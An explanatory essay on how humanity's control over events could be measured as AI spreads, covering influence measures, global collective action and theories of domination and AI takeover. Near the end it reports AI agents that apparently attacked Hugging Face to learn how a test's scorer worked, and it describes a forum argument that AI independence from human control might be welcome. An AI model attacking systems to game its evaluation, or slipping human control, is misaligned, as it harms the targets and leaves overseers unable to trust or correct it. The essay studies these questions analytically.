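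To measure AI's share of GDP alongside those of labour and capital, a statistician would have to work out how much of a firm's income to credit to AI, because nobody pays an AI system a wage. Using what firms pay for AI would badly understate its role where AI is cheap, so AI could do most of a country's work and still account for a small share of its GDP. Suppose a firm replaces 40 clerks, who each cost it 50,000 a year, with an AI service that does all their work for 100,000 a year. Labour's income falls by 2 million, AI's measured income rises by 100,000, and the rest becomes profit or lower prices.

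The fraction of corporate decisions made by AI comes closer to measuring influence, because it concerns who decides. But it has the same weighting problem as the democracy index. If one firm in a hundred hands its major decisions to AI and earns 60% of the group's revenue, AI runs 1% of the firms but 60% of the business. Counting would also be hard, because board minutes recording that the directors approved a factory would look the same if the directors had approved everything the system suggested for three years. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads is the closest existing figure, but it covers only one company.

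Even a perfect count would show only who made the decisions. An investigator would also need to know how many of those decisions the firm's executives could have changed.

Unsupervised spending is hard to count too. Payment records show who paid and how much, but they don't ordinarily show whether a person looked at the purchase first. Anthropic's trial market for its employees, where AI delegates spent just over $4,000, is a rare case where the amount is known. A total for a whole economy would be useful, especially if it separated spending within a budget that a person had set from spending that no person had authorised, since only unauthorised spending points towards transfer.

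Real measurements do exist for content. In October 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of new ones since late 2024. The answer changes with the unit here too. In a separate analysis, Graphite found that AI had written only about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. Kulveit and colleagues ask about content that many people consume, so the lower figure is more relevant, though a proper answer would count hours of reading and viewing. Detectors also make mistakes, and it isn't clear how to classify an article that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

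Neither figure shows who chose what the articles say. If one company had AI write a million articles promoting its products, the AI share would rise, but the influence would be the company's.

The complexity of legislation is the easiest of the five to measure, and probably the least informative. Kulveit and colleagues propose it as a stand-in for whether people can understand the law. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, by Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, reports that federal legislation in the United States and Germany grew much longer and more interconnected from 1994 to 2018. People wrote those laws, so a further increase would continue an old trend and wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI was the cause. Complex laws also concentrate influence among people who can afford good lawyers. And a law could become simpler while people lost influence over it. For example, a one-line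 statute that left all planning decisions to an AI system would be easy to read, but a resident couldn't use it to judge her chances of getting a permit.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how well traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. To do this, researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's study of US policy every few years. It compared what the government did with what ordinary citizens and economic elites wanted. If policy came to follow the wishes of elites even more closely and those of citizens even less, influence would have become more concentrated. If the wishes of every group they could identify stopped predicting policy, that would be a reason to suspect that influence had shifted to AI. A deadlocked legislature would produce the same result, though, so researchers would also have to check whether policy was still changing.

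## Does humanity as a whole have control that could be measured?

Gilens and Page could compare US policy with Americans' wishes because one government makes that policy. Nobody makes policy for the whole world, so a claim that humanity is losing control needs a different test. An investigator can test the baker's influence by supposing that the baker wants something else, but to test humanity's influence this way, the investigator has to decide what it would mean for eight billion people to want something else.

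A researcher could change one person's choice at a time, record how much difference each change makes, and add up the results to get summed influence. She could imagine everyone cooperating on a single aim and ask what they could bring about, which is their joint capacity. Or she could leave people as divided and badly organised as they are, and ask whether events would go differently if their shared goals were different. This would measure steering, which is how far events actually follow shared goals.

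These three measures can differ, as they did in the town that wanted a meadow and got warehouses. The residents' summed influence over the riverside was probably small but above zero, since one resident's objection might have moved a loading bay. Their joint capacity may have been complete, because twenty thousand people acting together could have replaced the council and switched off its planning system. Their steering was zero, because the plans stayed the same even though nearly everyone came to want the meadow.

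### Ozone, carbon and warheads

Humanity has faced a few problems that no country could solve alone, and their outcomes differ enough to test the three meanings.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. On climate change, governments signed a convention in 1992 and agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. Nine states hold them, and nobody has used one in war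 since 1945.

| | Ozone layer | Climate | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | Mostly with a few governments and manufacturers | Spread over billions of people | Mostly with the leaders of nine states |
| Joint capacity | Enough to repair it | Enough to stop further warming, too late to keep it under 1°C | Enough to dismantle the weapons, not to forget how to build them |
| Steering | Strong | Weak | Unclear, because luck may explain the result |

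Summed influence is easiest to calculate for the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect whoever emits it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Fossil fuel emissions of roughly 38 billion tonnes a year therefore add about 0.017°C annually, an average of about two trillionths of a degree for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. These effects add up without the overlaps that complicated the 1,000 purchases.

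The sum of people's influence includes every effect they have, wanted or not, so it rises when they burn more coal. By this measure, humanity has far more influence over the global temperature than it had in 1900, although most governments say they want the warming to stop.

Nuclear weapons make the problem worse. Suppose each of the nine leaders of nuclear-armed states could start a nuclear war alone, and none intends to. Each then has full influence, counted as one, over whether there is a war this year, so their influences add up to nine. If a tenth state builds a bomb, the sum rises to ten, while the chance of avoiding a war presumably falls.

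The sum also grows with the size of the group, even when the group decides only one question. If everyone in the town votes at random in a referendum, their Penrose powers add up to about 113. In an imaginary referendum of 8.2 billion people, the sum would be about 72,000.

### How many people are enough?

Joint capacity avoids these oddities because it concerns what people could achieve on purpose. For any particular goal and deadline, people acting together either could succeed or could not, and diplomats have had to estimate how much participation is enough. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries had joined, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the CFCs the world consumed in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a climate treaty, needed 55 countries, including industrialised ones that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990.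 It took effect in 2005 without the United States and set no limits on China's emissions. The countries that met its threshold were far too few to solve the problem, and world emissions kept rising.

Joint capacity also ignores how hard it is to get people to cooperate. Suppose a harmful product disappears only if every manufacturer agrees to stop making it, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do. With 10 manufacturers, the chance that all agree is about 60%. With 100, it is about 0.6%. Their joint capacity is the same in both cases, because together they could end the harm.

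Real decisions depend on one another, which can help people act together. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so each new member gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join. No climate treaty has done this on a comparable scale.

Humanity can also lose a capacity over time. In 1990 people acting together could still have kept warming below 1°C. Now they would first have to remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, which nobody can do quickly. An investigator could therefore list goals and note when each became impossible, but such a list would give very little warning about AI. In the committee of five, the human bloc decided every vote until it lost its third seat, and then its power dropped sharply. If all eight billion people wanted to switch off the world's data centres, they could probably still do so long after most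 of them had lost any influence over what the data centres were doing.

### Getting what people want, and getting it by luck

Steering is closest to what people usually mean when they worry about humanity losing control. It requires more than what Kulveit and colleagues call alignment, because people must get what they want and events must also be able to change when people's goals change.

The ozone layer passes this test fairly clearly. Hardly anyone wants more skin cancer, and manufacturers would probably have kept selling CFCs for years if governments hadn't acted. Luck also helped, because chemists found affordable substitutes.

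Many people seem to share the goal of limiting climate change, but events follow that goal only loosely. A survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published by Peter Andre and colleagues in 2024, found that 89% wanted their governments to do more. About 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. If people underestimate how many others agree with them, they may fail to act on a goal they already share. It is easy to want the government to do more, though, and the survey couldn't show how much more the same people would pay for petrol.

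It is hard to tell whether humanity has avoided nuclear war through control or luck. Suppose the true risk had been 1% in each of the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would be about 46%. If the risk had been ten times smaller, the chance would be about 93%. Because this outcome is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, it is weak evidence that anybody was in control. Records of near misses, and of what officials did to stop them from escalating, are more informative than the absence of war.

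### Four conditions for being in control

Chin and colleagues, who define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, exclude anything that would happen regardless. The sun rises every day just as people would like, and nobody controls it. Their four conditions are:

- The entity can set plausible goals, and can replace them when they fail or stop being worthwhile.
- It has a working loop in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the effect.
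- It has "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
- The goals of its parts fit its own goals wherever the two meet. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company whether they also want to learn the guitar.

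Their example of humanity meeting the loop condition is the ozone layer. Scientists sensed that it was thinning, governments decided to ban CFCs, and the bans worked. The case also fits the remaining conditions. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments first agreed to halve CFC production by 1999, but soon replaced this goal with a complete phase-out. Richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, which added capacity. When some factories in eastern China apparently went on making a banned CFC, monitoring stations detected the gas, researchers reported it in 2018, and emissions fell again.

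Humanity senses climate change very well, and most of the failure to control it comes from a poor fit between countries' goals. Each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone, so a government can sincerely want the world to emit less while hoping that others will do the cutting. Nuclear weapons strain humanity's capacity to respond, because a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour. No world body could deliberate in that time, so the decision falls to a few people and their machines. Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of the United Nations and of treaties may be an advantage, since it gives people time to check that a new goal is good for them. That is plausible for the UN's development goals, and the ozone layer could tolerate the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol.

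Chin and colleagues concede that humanity lacks the central authority of a coordinated group and has no control loop that anyone designed. They also concede that its goals emerge as billions of people argue, imitate and trade. They still think it makes sense to speak of humanity's goals, and their best argument uses the field of mathematics as an example. Nobody instructed the field to discover truths, but an observer can infer from what mathematicians do that this is one of its goals.

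If investigators inferred humanity's goals from its behaviour, humanity could hardly fail. Rising emissions would count as success in getting cheap energy, and an arms race as success in getting weapons. To call an outcome a failure, an investigator needs evidence about goals that is independent of the outcome, such as surveys, votes or treaties. Chin and colleagues treat war as counterproductive because they assume that humanity aims at its own betterment. Most people would accept that assumption, but "betterment" is too vague to settle nearly any hard choice.

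Their framework also treats control as a yes-or-no question about a particular goal and a means of pursuing it, rather than as a quantity. The answer depends on whether the goal is plausible and the means reliable. Humanity can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even where one is a step towards the other. Adding up the yeses would require a complete list of goals, and whoever wrote the list would largely determine the total.

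### Nobody to decide and no agreed ranking

The most basic objection is that humanity isn't the sort of thing that can control anything. It has no procedure for turning its members' judgements into one consistent set, which List and Pettit require of a group agent. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people, such as strangers in a subway carriage, could be responsible for anything as a collection. She thought they could be responsible for failing to stop one passenger from attacking another, if together they could easily have done so. Where the right action isn't obvious, she thought they could be responsible for failing to agree on a way of deciding what to do.

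Held's argument supports a middle position on humanity. The passengers could stop the attack together, and may be to blame for not doing so, even before they have any means of making decisions as a group. But her handful of passengers can see one another, and the argument is much harder to extend to eight billion people, most of whom will never know who the others are.

The climate ethicist Elizabeth Cripps uses a looser idea than a group agent. On her account, people form a collectivity if they depend on one another to achieve some shared goal or protect some fundamental interest, even if they don't realise it. Humanity plausibly qualifies, because everyone's health depends on what other people do to the air. A collectivity can have common interests without being able to make decisions. An investigator might be able to measure steering against those interests, at least for needs as basic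 as food and a liveable climate.

Beyond such basic needs, people disagree, and there are limits to how their preferences can be combined. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individuals' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking should always prevail.

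Majority voting shows what goes wrong. Suppose the world consists of three equal groups with different views about global warming.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islanders | Cut emissions | Reflect sunlight | Adapt |
| Farmers | Reflect sunlight | Adapt | Cut emissions |
| Oil producers | Adapt | Cut emissions | Reflect sunlight |

Suppose the world consists of three equally large groups. Islanders and oil producers prefer cutting emissions to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, islanders and farmers prefer reflecting sunlight to adapting, and farmers and oil producers prefer adapting to cutting emissions. Whichever option the world chooses, two-thirds of its people would prefer one of the others. An investigator couldn't test whether events followed humanity's preference, because humanity as a whole has no consistent preference among the three.

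Arrow's result applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A rule that also used how strongly people felt could avoid the problem, provided someone could compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's. The problem also disappears when people agree. If all three groups put nuclear war last, the world's ranking can put it last too. So the idea of humanity steering makes sense for the few goals that nearly everyone shares, and it becomes more arbitrary as an investigator adds goals that people dispute.

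Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, treats humanity as an agent in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He compares it to an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than its wisdom, and asks whether humanity as a whole is patient or prudent, as one might ask about a person. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2020), he concedes that "humanity is not a coherent agent". The version in the Khaleej Times adds that people constantly compete and struggle to act together. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* goes further than Ord, arguing that humanity shows collective agency and something like free will, and might one day be a truly autonomous agent.

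Ord's comparison works well for judging how humanity behaves, because a group can be reckless even if each member is careful. It is less useful for measuring control, because his humanity also includes the roughly hundred billion people who have died and everyone still to be born. The unborn can't act, so they add nothing to summed influence, but counting their wishes could greatly change a measure of steering. Suppose six billion of the eight billion people alive favour cheap fuel over a cooler climate. A policy that gave them cheap fuel would match the wishes of 75% of people. If the investigator also counted ten billion people not yet born, and assumed they would all want the cooler climate, the figure would drop to 33%.

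### "We never had control"

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward Lee argues that the worry about losing control starts from a mistake, because the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything is "patently absurd". He also rejects the idea that engineers control technology on everyone else's behalf. For most of his career he thought of his software as his own creation. He now thinks that existing tools, libraries and programming languages shaped it more than his decisions did, and that users then determined which programs survived. He compares this to an observation by the French philosopher Alain that boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, while badly made ones sink, so the sea, in a sense, determines their design.

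Lee thinks engineers supply mutations in technology and society selects among them, while the technology in turn changes society. He compares this to steering a car on roads that shift with every turn. He concludes that humans can't lose control of AI because they never had control of technology. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) adds that good outcomes would be far from assured even if every deliberate design decision were ethical.

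Lee then concedes that people can "nudge the process", and that gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker. This weakens his conclusion considerably, at least for anyone concerned with influence. If society can nudge technology today and couldn't tomorrow, it would have lost something important, whether or not it ever had "control". He also doubts that outlawing particular technologies works. The ban on CFCs is a fairly clear counterexample, although a gas made in a limited number of factories is much easier to ban than software.

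Chin and colleagues reply similarly to Watson and Brezovec, two theorists who call control over social systems a collapsing "fantasy" and recommend that people attune themselves to such systems. Attunement means observing how a system works and changing the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues point out that this is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company, for example, gets its parcels delivered by offering bonuses and setting routes, without driving every lorry itself.

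Competition is a more serious challenge. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic competition can push societies along much the same technological path, whatever their members prefer. A society that refuses a useful weapon or machine may lose ground to one that adopts it, so over the long run the societies that survive are those that adopt such technologies. People in each society make real choices, but those choices have little effect on the overall direction. This extends to the whole of history the argument about the two leaders who both hand over to AI.

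The three test cases suggest where the argument applies. Nuclear weapons fit it well until the 1980s, as rival powers built far more warheads than any plausible purpose required. They fit it less well afterwards, when the superpowers dismantled most of their stock and South Africa gave up its bombs. CFCs hardly fit it at all, presumably because a country that banned them put itself at little disadvantage to its rivals. Dafoe's mechanism gives a reason to expect less steering wherever restraint brings a disadvantage that rivals can exploit, but it doesn't show that steering is always zero. If AI gives a large advantage to whoever deploys it with the least supervision, the argument will apply to AI as it did to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

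The economist Robin Hanson adds that even people's goals change without anyone steering them. In essays since 2024, he has argued that the world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink or disappear. Now that a few large cultures cover most of the world, this selection is weak, and values can drift in ways that damage the societies holding them. His example is falling birth rates. Movements sometimes change a culture on purpose, as the campaign against slavery did. But if people's goals drift, events could follow those goals perfectly and still lead to a future that no earlier generation would have chosen.

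AI could speed up that drift. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. An investigator measuring steering would have to decide whether to use the goals people had before or after the algorithmic feed was switched on.

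### What humanity could lose to AI

These difficulties matter for deciding what would count as humanity's disempowerment. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms that AI could cause. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Power over others can also be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach has it with the players' consent and uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, including their access to food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

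Domination and incapacitation happen to individuals, so an investigator could count the people affected. But she couldn't simply subtract what people lose from what AI systems gain. Bales avoids calling power zero-sum partly because the gains and losses would need "a common measure that can be meaningfully summed".

Bales applies disenfranchisement to humanity as a whole and sets a very low bar for avoiding it. If one human dictator ruled the world according to his whims and everyone else had lost all influence, humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be shaping the world. Disenfranchisement therefore corresponds to the human share H falling towards 0, and does not depend on how concentrated influence is among people.

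Bales also describes a future in which humanity flourishes on Earth and keeps most of its resources, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would have more power-to than they have today, but would be almost completely disenfranchised. Whether that is a loss depends on what humanity had before. Nobody has ever influenced the rest of the galaxy, so people would be losing the possibility of influencing it in the future. Of the three measures, only joint capacity could detect that loss.

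Two of Bales's marginal cases test the definition of influence used here. In the first, humans die out after leaving a plan that AI systems carry out. Bales allows that humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. By this definition it wouldn't be, because nobody would be left whose change of mind could alter anything, as with the dictator's last instructions. In the second, AI systems shape what people believe and want, and so guide civilisation through them. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Events would closely follow human goals, so a naive measure of steering would show humanity more in control than ever.

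Bales thinks the likelihood of any of this depends largely on whether AI systems will pursue goals on a vast scale and over long periods. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share trade would have little reason to run civilisation. He regards the arguments that AI will have unbounded goals as speculative.

### A score from 0 to 1

Sienicki and Sienicki make the most direct attempt to measure humanity's influence with a single number. Their score for effective human agency is 0 when people have no meaningful influence and 1 when they have strong influence. High agency requires that people can, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions, and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but not that they supervise every action or understand every machine.

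They pair the score with a probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence after a specified AI process. The probability is useful because the score describes only one moment. Two worlds could both score 0.3, one because people have temporarily handed over a lot of work and the other because nobody remembers how to take it back.

The score is only a first step toward a measurement, and Sienicki and Sienicki say it isn't a calibrated scale. They don't settle the distribution of influence or which decisions must remain open to challenge. Even if they did, someone would have to combine the decisions into one score, and different methods can give different results that are all truthful summaries. Suppose a panel scored human agency at 0.9 for the ozone layer, 0.4 for the climate and 0.5 for nuclear weapons. The average is 0.6. The lowest score is 0.4, which may be a better summary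 if a single failure could be fatal. Multiplying the scores, as one might for a chain of safeguards that must all hold, gives 0.18.

The score also doesn't specify which kind of control it measures. Summed influence is a quantity, at least where effects are additive, but a rise in it can be bad. Joint capacity gives a threshold for each goal, the date after which people acting together could no longer achieve it. Steering can be a matter of degree only after someone has chosen the goals, so any figure for it depends on disputed preferences, except for the few goals nearly everyone holds. A single scale from 0 to 1 would have to convert all three to a common measure, and nobody has a rule for doing that.

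A short list of specific questions would be more useful. For a goal that almost everyone shares, such as avoiding an accidental nuclear war, investigators could record each year whether existing institutions could still achieve it, how many governments or companies would have to agree, and how long they would need. The answers wouldn't add up to a measure of humanity's total control, but a change in any of them would be hard to dismiss. Suppose ten companies could halt the training of new AI models within a week, and two years later it would take forty companies and three months. People would have lost some control over AI, even if they could still stop the training.

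## Which unit should count, and why?

If ten companies could halt the training of new AI models, humanity would have some control over AI, even if nobody outside those companies had any. Whether that is enough depends on what we want influence to do. It might protect each person from living at someone else's mercy, keep governments and firms open to challenge, or keep the long-term future open to human choice.

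### Only people have complaints

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defends the republican view that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her choices, a view Oberman also draws on. Interfering means removing one of her options, attaching a penalty to it, misleading her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone who has this power dominates her even without using it. In one of Pettit's examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes, so she speaks only with the employer's permission.

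The counterfactual test of influence can't detect this, because what the worker says does depend on what she wants. An investigator would also have to change what the employer wants and see whether the worker could still speak. Similarly, the baker's 2 bits of empowerment would be the same whether or not the clerk who granted her requests could start refusing them on a whim.

Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving home. His test is whether people can look each other in the eye without the other's power giving them good reason for fear or deference. States and firms can dominate people too, but he assumes that the domination of a group matters only because of how it affects the group's members.

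In *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny (2023) objects to living as another person's inferior. Sharp's *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2023) explains that Kolodny thinks unequal power, authority or regard makes someone an inferior unless something tempers it, for example if the inequality covers only one area of life or is easy to escape. Nobody can easily escape the state, which Kolodny says is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He therefore adds conditions for officials, such as having no more discretion than impersonal reasons justify and giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence their decisions.

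Both theories condemn a human oligarchy. When ten of the 100 people in the earlier example took all the influence, the human share H stayed at 1, so humanity as a whole lost no influence. But the other 90 would have no say in what the ten did, and they would live at the mercy of the ten and rank below them.

The two theories disagree about kind rulers. Pettit's example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora would have no complaint of inferiority if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted his power. Pettit thinks Torvald would still dominate her.

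Kolodny and Pettit also seem to disagree about AI. Kolodny holds that only a natural person can be someone's superior, so if uncontrolled AI systems made every decision, people could all equally have no influence, and nobody would be inferior to anybody else. He accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable, but he finds inferiority more objectionable. Pettit's theory extends to AI more easily, because he counts any system as an agent if it reliably achieves goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of its surroundings. Bales thinks that AI systems in control of vital military and economic systems would plausibly dominate people even if they never exercised that control.

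Equal influence is also a weak requirement for voting rules. On Kolodny's account, two voters have equal influence if they have equal power by Penrose's measure. The committee of five therefore meets the requirement under both majority rule and unanimity, although each member has six times as much power under majority rule. Kolodny acknowledges that a society with a permanent minority or gerrymandered districts could also meet it.

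Kolodny's main objection to Pettit is that nobody could escape domination, since enough people could always band together against her. Pettit answers that people who might form such a group don't yet have power over her, so she should worry only to the extent that the group is likely to form. Kolodny also argues that a people strong enough to check the state could dominate individuals. Pettit compares the people to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. AI could weaken this reply if it helped millions of people make new plans together.

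### Influence where people can contest it

Protecting individuals requires institutions. Pettit argues that people can't rely on the powerful to be kind, so they need laws, and then protection from the state that makes them. He wants citizens to be able to stop the state from confining them within its borders, treating similar cases differently, or choosing laws without regard to their views. They do this partly by choosing who governs and partly by contesting decisions in court, in the media and on the streets.

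No system can give everyone the decisions they want, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". Under this test, people who learn that the state will build a prison near their homes should have good reason to think that they were unlucky, and that the system would have made the same decision even without any hostility towards them.

An investigator could apply part of this test to an automated system by rerunning its decisions. Suppose the town's planning system refuses 200 applications, and 12 of them succeed when she removes the applicants' names and family connections. Those 12 people were refused because of their names or connections, but the other 188 may just have been unlucky, if residents had a fair chance to contest the rules the system applied.

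Institutions are a practical unit to measure because someone can act on the findings. A court can order a ministry to reconsider 12 refusals, but nobody could issue an order about humanity's share of influence. Sharp suggests dividing the state's power among more offices, rotating officeholders, choosing some by lot, and making it easier to move to another country. He also warns against relying on elections alone, because people who have one vote among a million in choosing their ruler are still under that ruler's power.

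The objection to counting institutions is that they matter only for the people they serve, as Pettit and Kolodny would agree. Even when influence is spread across many institutions, few people may control them. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, yet almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

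Looking only at institutions can also miss influence over things that no institution runs, such as a shared culture. In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses complaints about the "material and symbolic frameworks" that people share. He suggests either giving everyone equal influence over these frameworks or changing them so that they don't give some people more power than others.

### A future that stays open

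The argument for using humanity as the unit is that some losses could never be reversed. People who aren't born yet can't vote or go to court, so their choices depend on what earlier generations leave open. Bales adds that people who care whether humanity survives now make many decisions, and that this safeguard would disappear if AI systems without that concern took over.

However, one ruler could satisfy this standard, since a human dictatorship doesn't disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense. A defender could reply that a human ruler may die, change her mind or lose power, so the future remains open.

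How open the future remains depends on how secure the ruler is. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has a 63% chance of falling within a century. If AI surveillance and policing reduce the annual chance to 0.01%, the chance over a century is 1%. 80,000 Hours expects people who gain power in this way to use AI to entrench themselves. For anyone who cares about an open future, it therefore matters how easily people could replace their rulers, as well as whether those rulers are human.

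### Would rule by a few people be better than rule by AI?

H distinguishes a takeover by one person from a takeover by AI, but either would leave everyone except the ruler living under a power they couldn't check.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, instead asks what the ruler would do with the power. In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that an AI ruler would be less bad than a human one. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers train AI to be honest and kind and can monitor it much more closely. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

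But people who seize power aren't a random sample of people, and the same is true of AI systems. Suppose values are scored so that higher is better, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 2 because their values are harder to predict. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who seized it would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −2.9. The AI systems that seized power would then have worse values than the people who did, even though AI systems have better values on average.

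Davidson thinks that whether an AI system seizes power depends more on whether it accepts human control than on how good its goals are, so an AI could take over and still want mostly good things. A person willing to take over the world is more likely than most people to be self-obsessed and ruthless. Such a person may also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely of an AI. He also expects an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a human could avoid them by following AI advice.

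Davidson also identifies a weakness in his argument. He expects developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in kindness. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how a test's scorer worked, behaved more like systems trained this way than like the "nice and ethical" systems he described in early 2025.

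Readers discussed Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. One argued that AI would be much more likely to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants extinction, while AI systems often learn goals that their trainers didn't intend. Another thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because harder alignment would make a takeover more likely and give the AI that took over worse values.

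One reply to the argument about extinction was that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace everyone and might prefer AI companions that were funnier or friendlier than people. The first reader answered that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, whether for love or for obedience. A brutal regime might also improve one day, but extinction is permanent.

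The chance of recovery seems the best reason to prefer a human ruler, but that reason is much weaker if AI makes the ruler almost impossible to remove. Another reader pointed out that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare futures in which it barely fails with futures in which it barely succeeds. An almost aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values, which makes the difference between an AI takeover and a human one smaller.

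### Do only humans count?

H treats any influence that passes to uncontrolled AI systems as a loss. One critic, in an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, questioned this by pointing out that the aristocracy lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats weren't necessarily worse off and most other people gained. If AI systems have interests of their own, their growing independence might be as welcome as that of children, provided they gain it peacefully and lawfully. The critic thought the important moral boundary was between beings that can feel and those that can't, and that AI systems might be among those that can.

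Other participants asked what people could trade once machines were better at nearly everything. The critic answered that people could live on their property, as retirees do. One participant replied that AI systems' capital might grow faster than people's, an objection similar to the one Davidson faced. The same participant doubted that laws could bind far more capable systems, since chimpanzees and dolphins could never have passed a law to keep people out of their habitats. The critic responded that the law already protects each individual, even though she is much weaker than the rest of society combined.

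This comparison leaves out who enforces the law. The people who enforce it now also need its protection. If AI systems enforced it and needed nothing from people, human rights would last only as long as the systems chose to respect them. People might live comfortably, but the systems would dominate them in Pettit's sense.

That gives people a complaint, but it doesn't show that AI systems have none. Pettit and Kolodny assume that complaints belong to natural persons, so they give no argument for excluding AI. If some AI systems have claims, an owner who can alter or delete such a system at will dominates it, and the obedience that keeps H at 1 could itself be wrong. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has interests that matter morally.

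### What each position would put on a dashboard

The last two columns again cover the group of 100 people, but in one case ten of them take all the influence, and in the other uncontrolled AI systems do.

| What one wants to protect | What to record | If ten people take all influence | If AI takes all influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from domination | How many people's jobs, homes or speech depend on an unchecked power | At least 90 of 100 | All 100 |
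| Equal standing among people | Gaps in influence, and how easily people can escape them | A very wide gap | No gap |
| Institutions that people can contest | Successful appeals, planted errors that officials catch, and time needed to reverse a decision | Appeals succeed only if the ten allow it | Appeals succeed only if the systems allow it |
| An open human future | H, and how easily people could replace whoever is in charge | H is 1, but replacement may be impossible | H is 0 |
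| Every being with interests | The same measures, plus evidence about AI systems' interests and treatment | Bad for most people, unclear for AI | Bad for people, possibly good for AI |

These measures need different kinds of evidence. People can be dominated without knowing it, so an investigator would have to examine contracts, laws and access to computer systems. Inferiority in Kolodny's sense requires people to be aware of it, so surveys would be more useful. To find out whether people could still replace whoever is in charge, the investigator would need to know who could refuse to cooperate and for how long.
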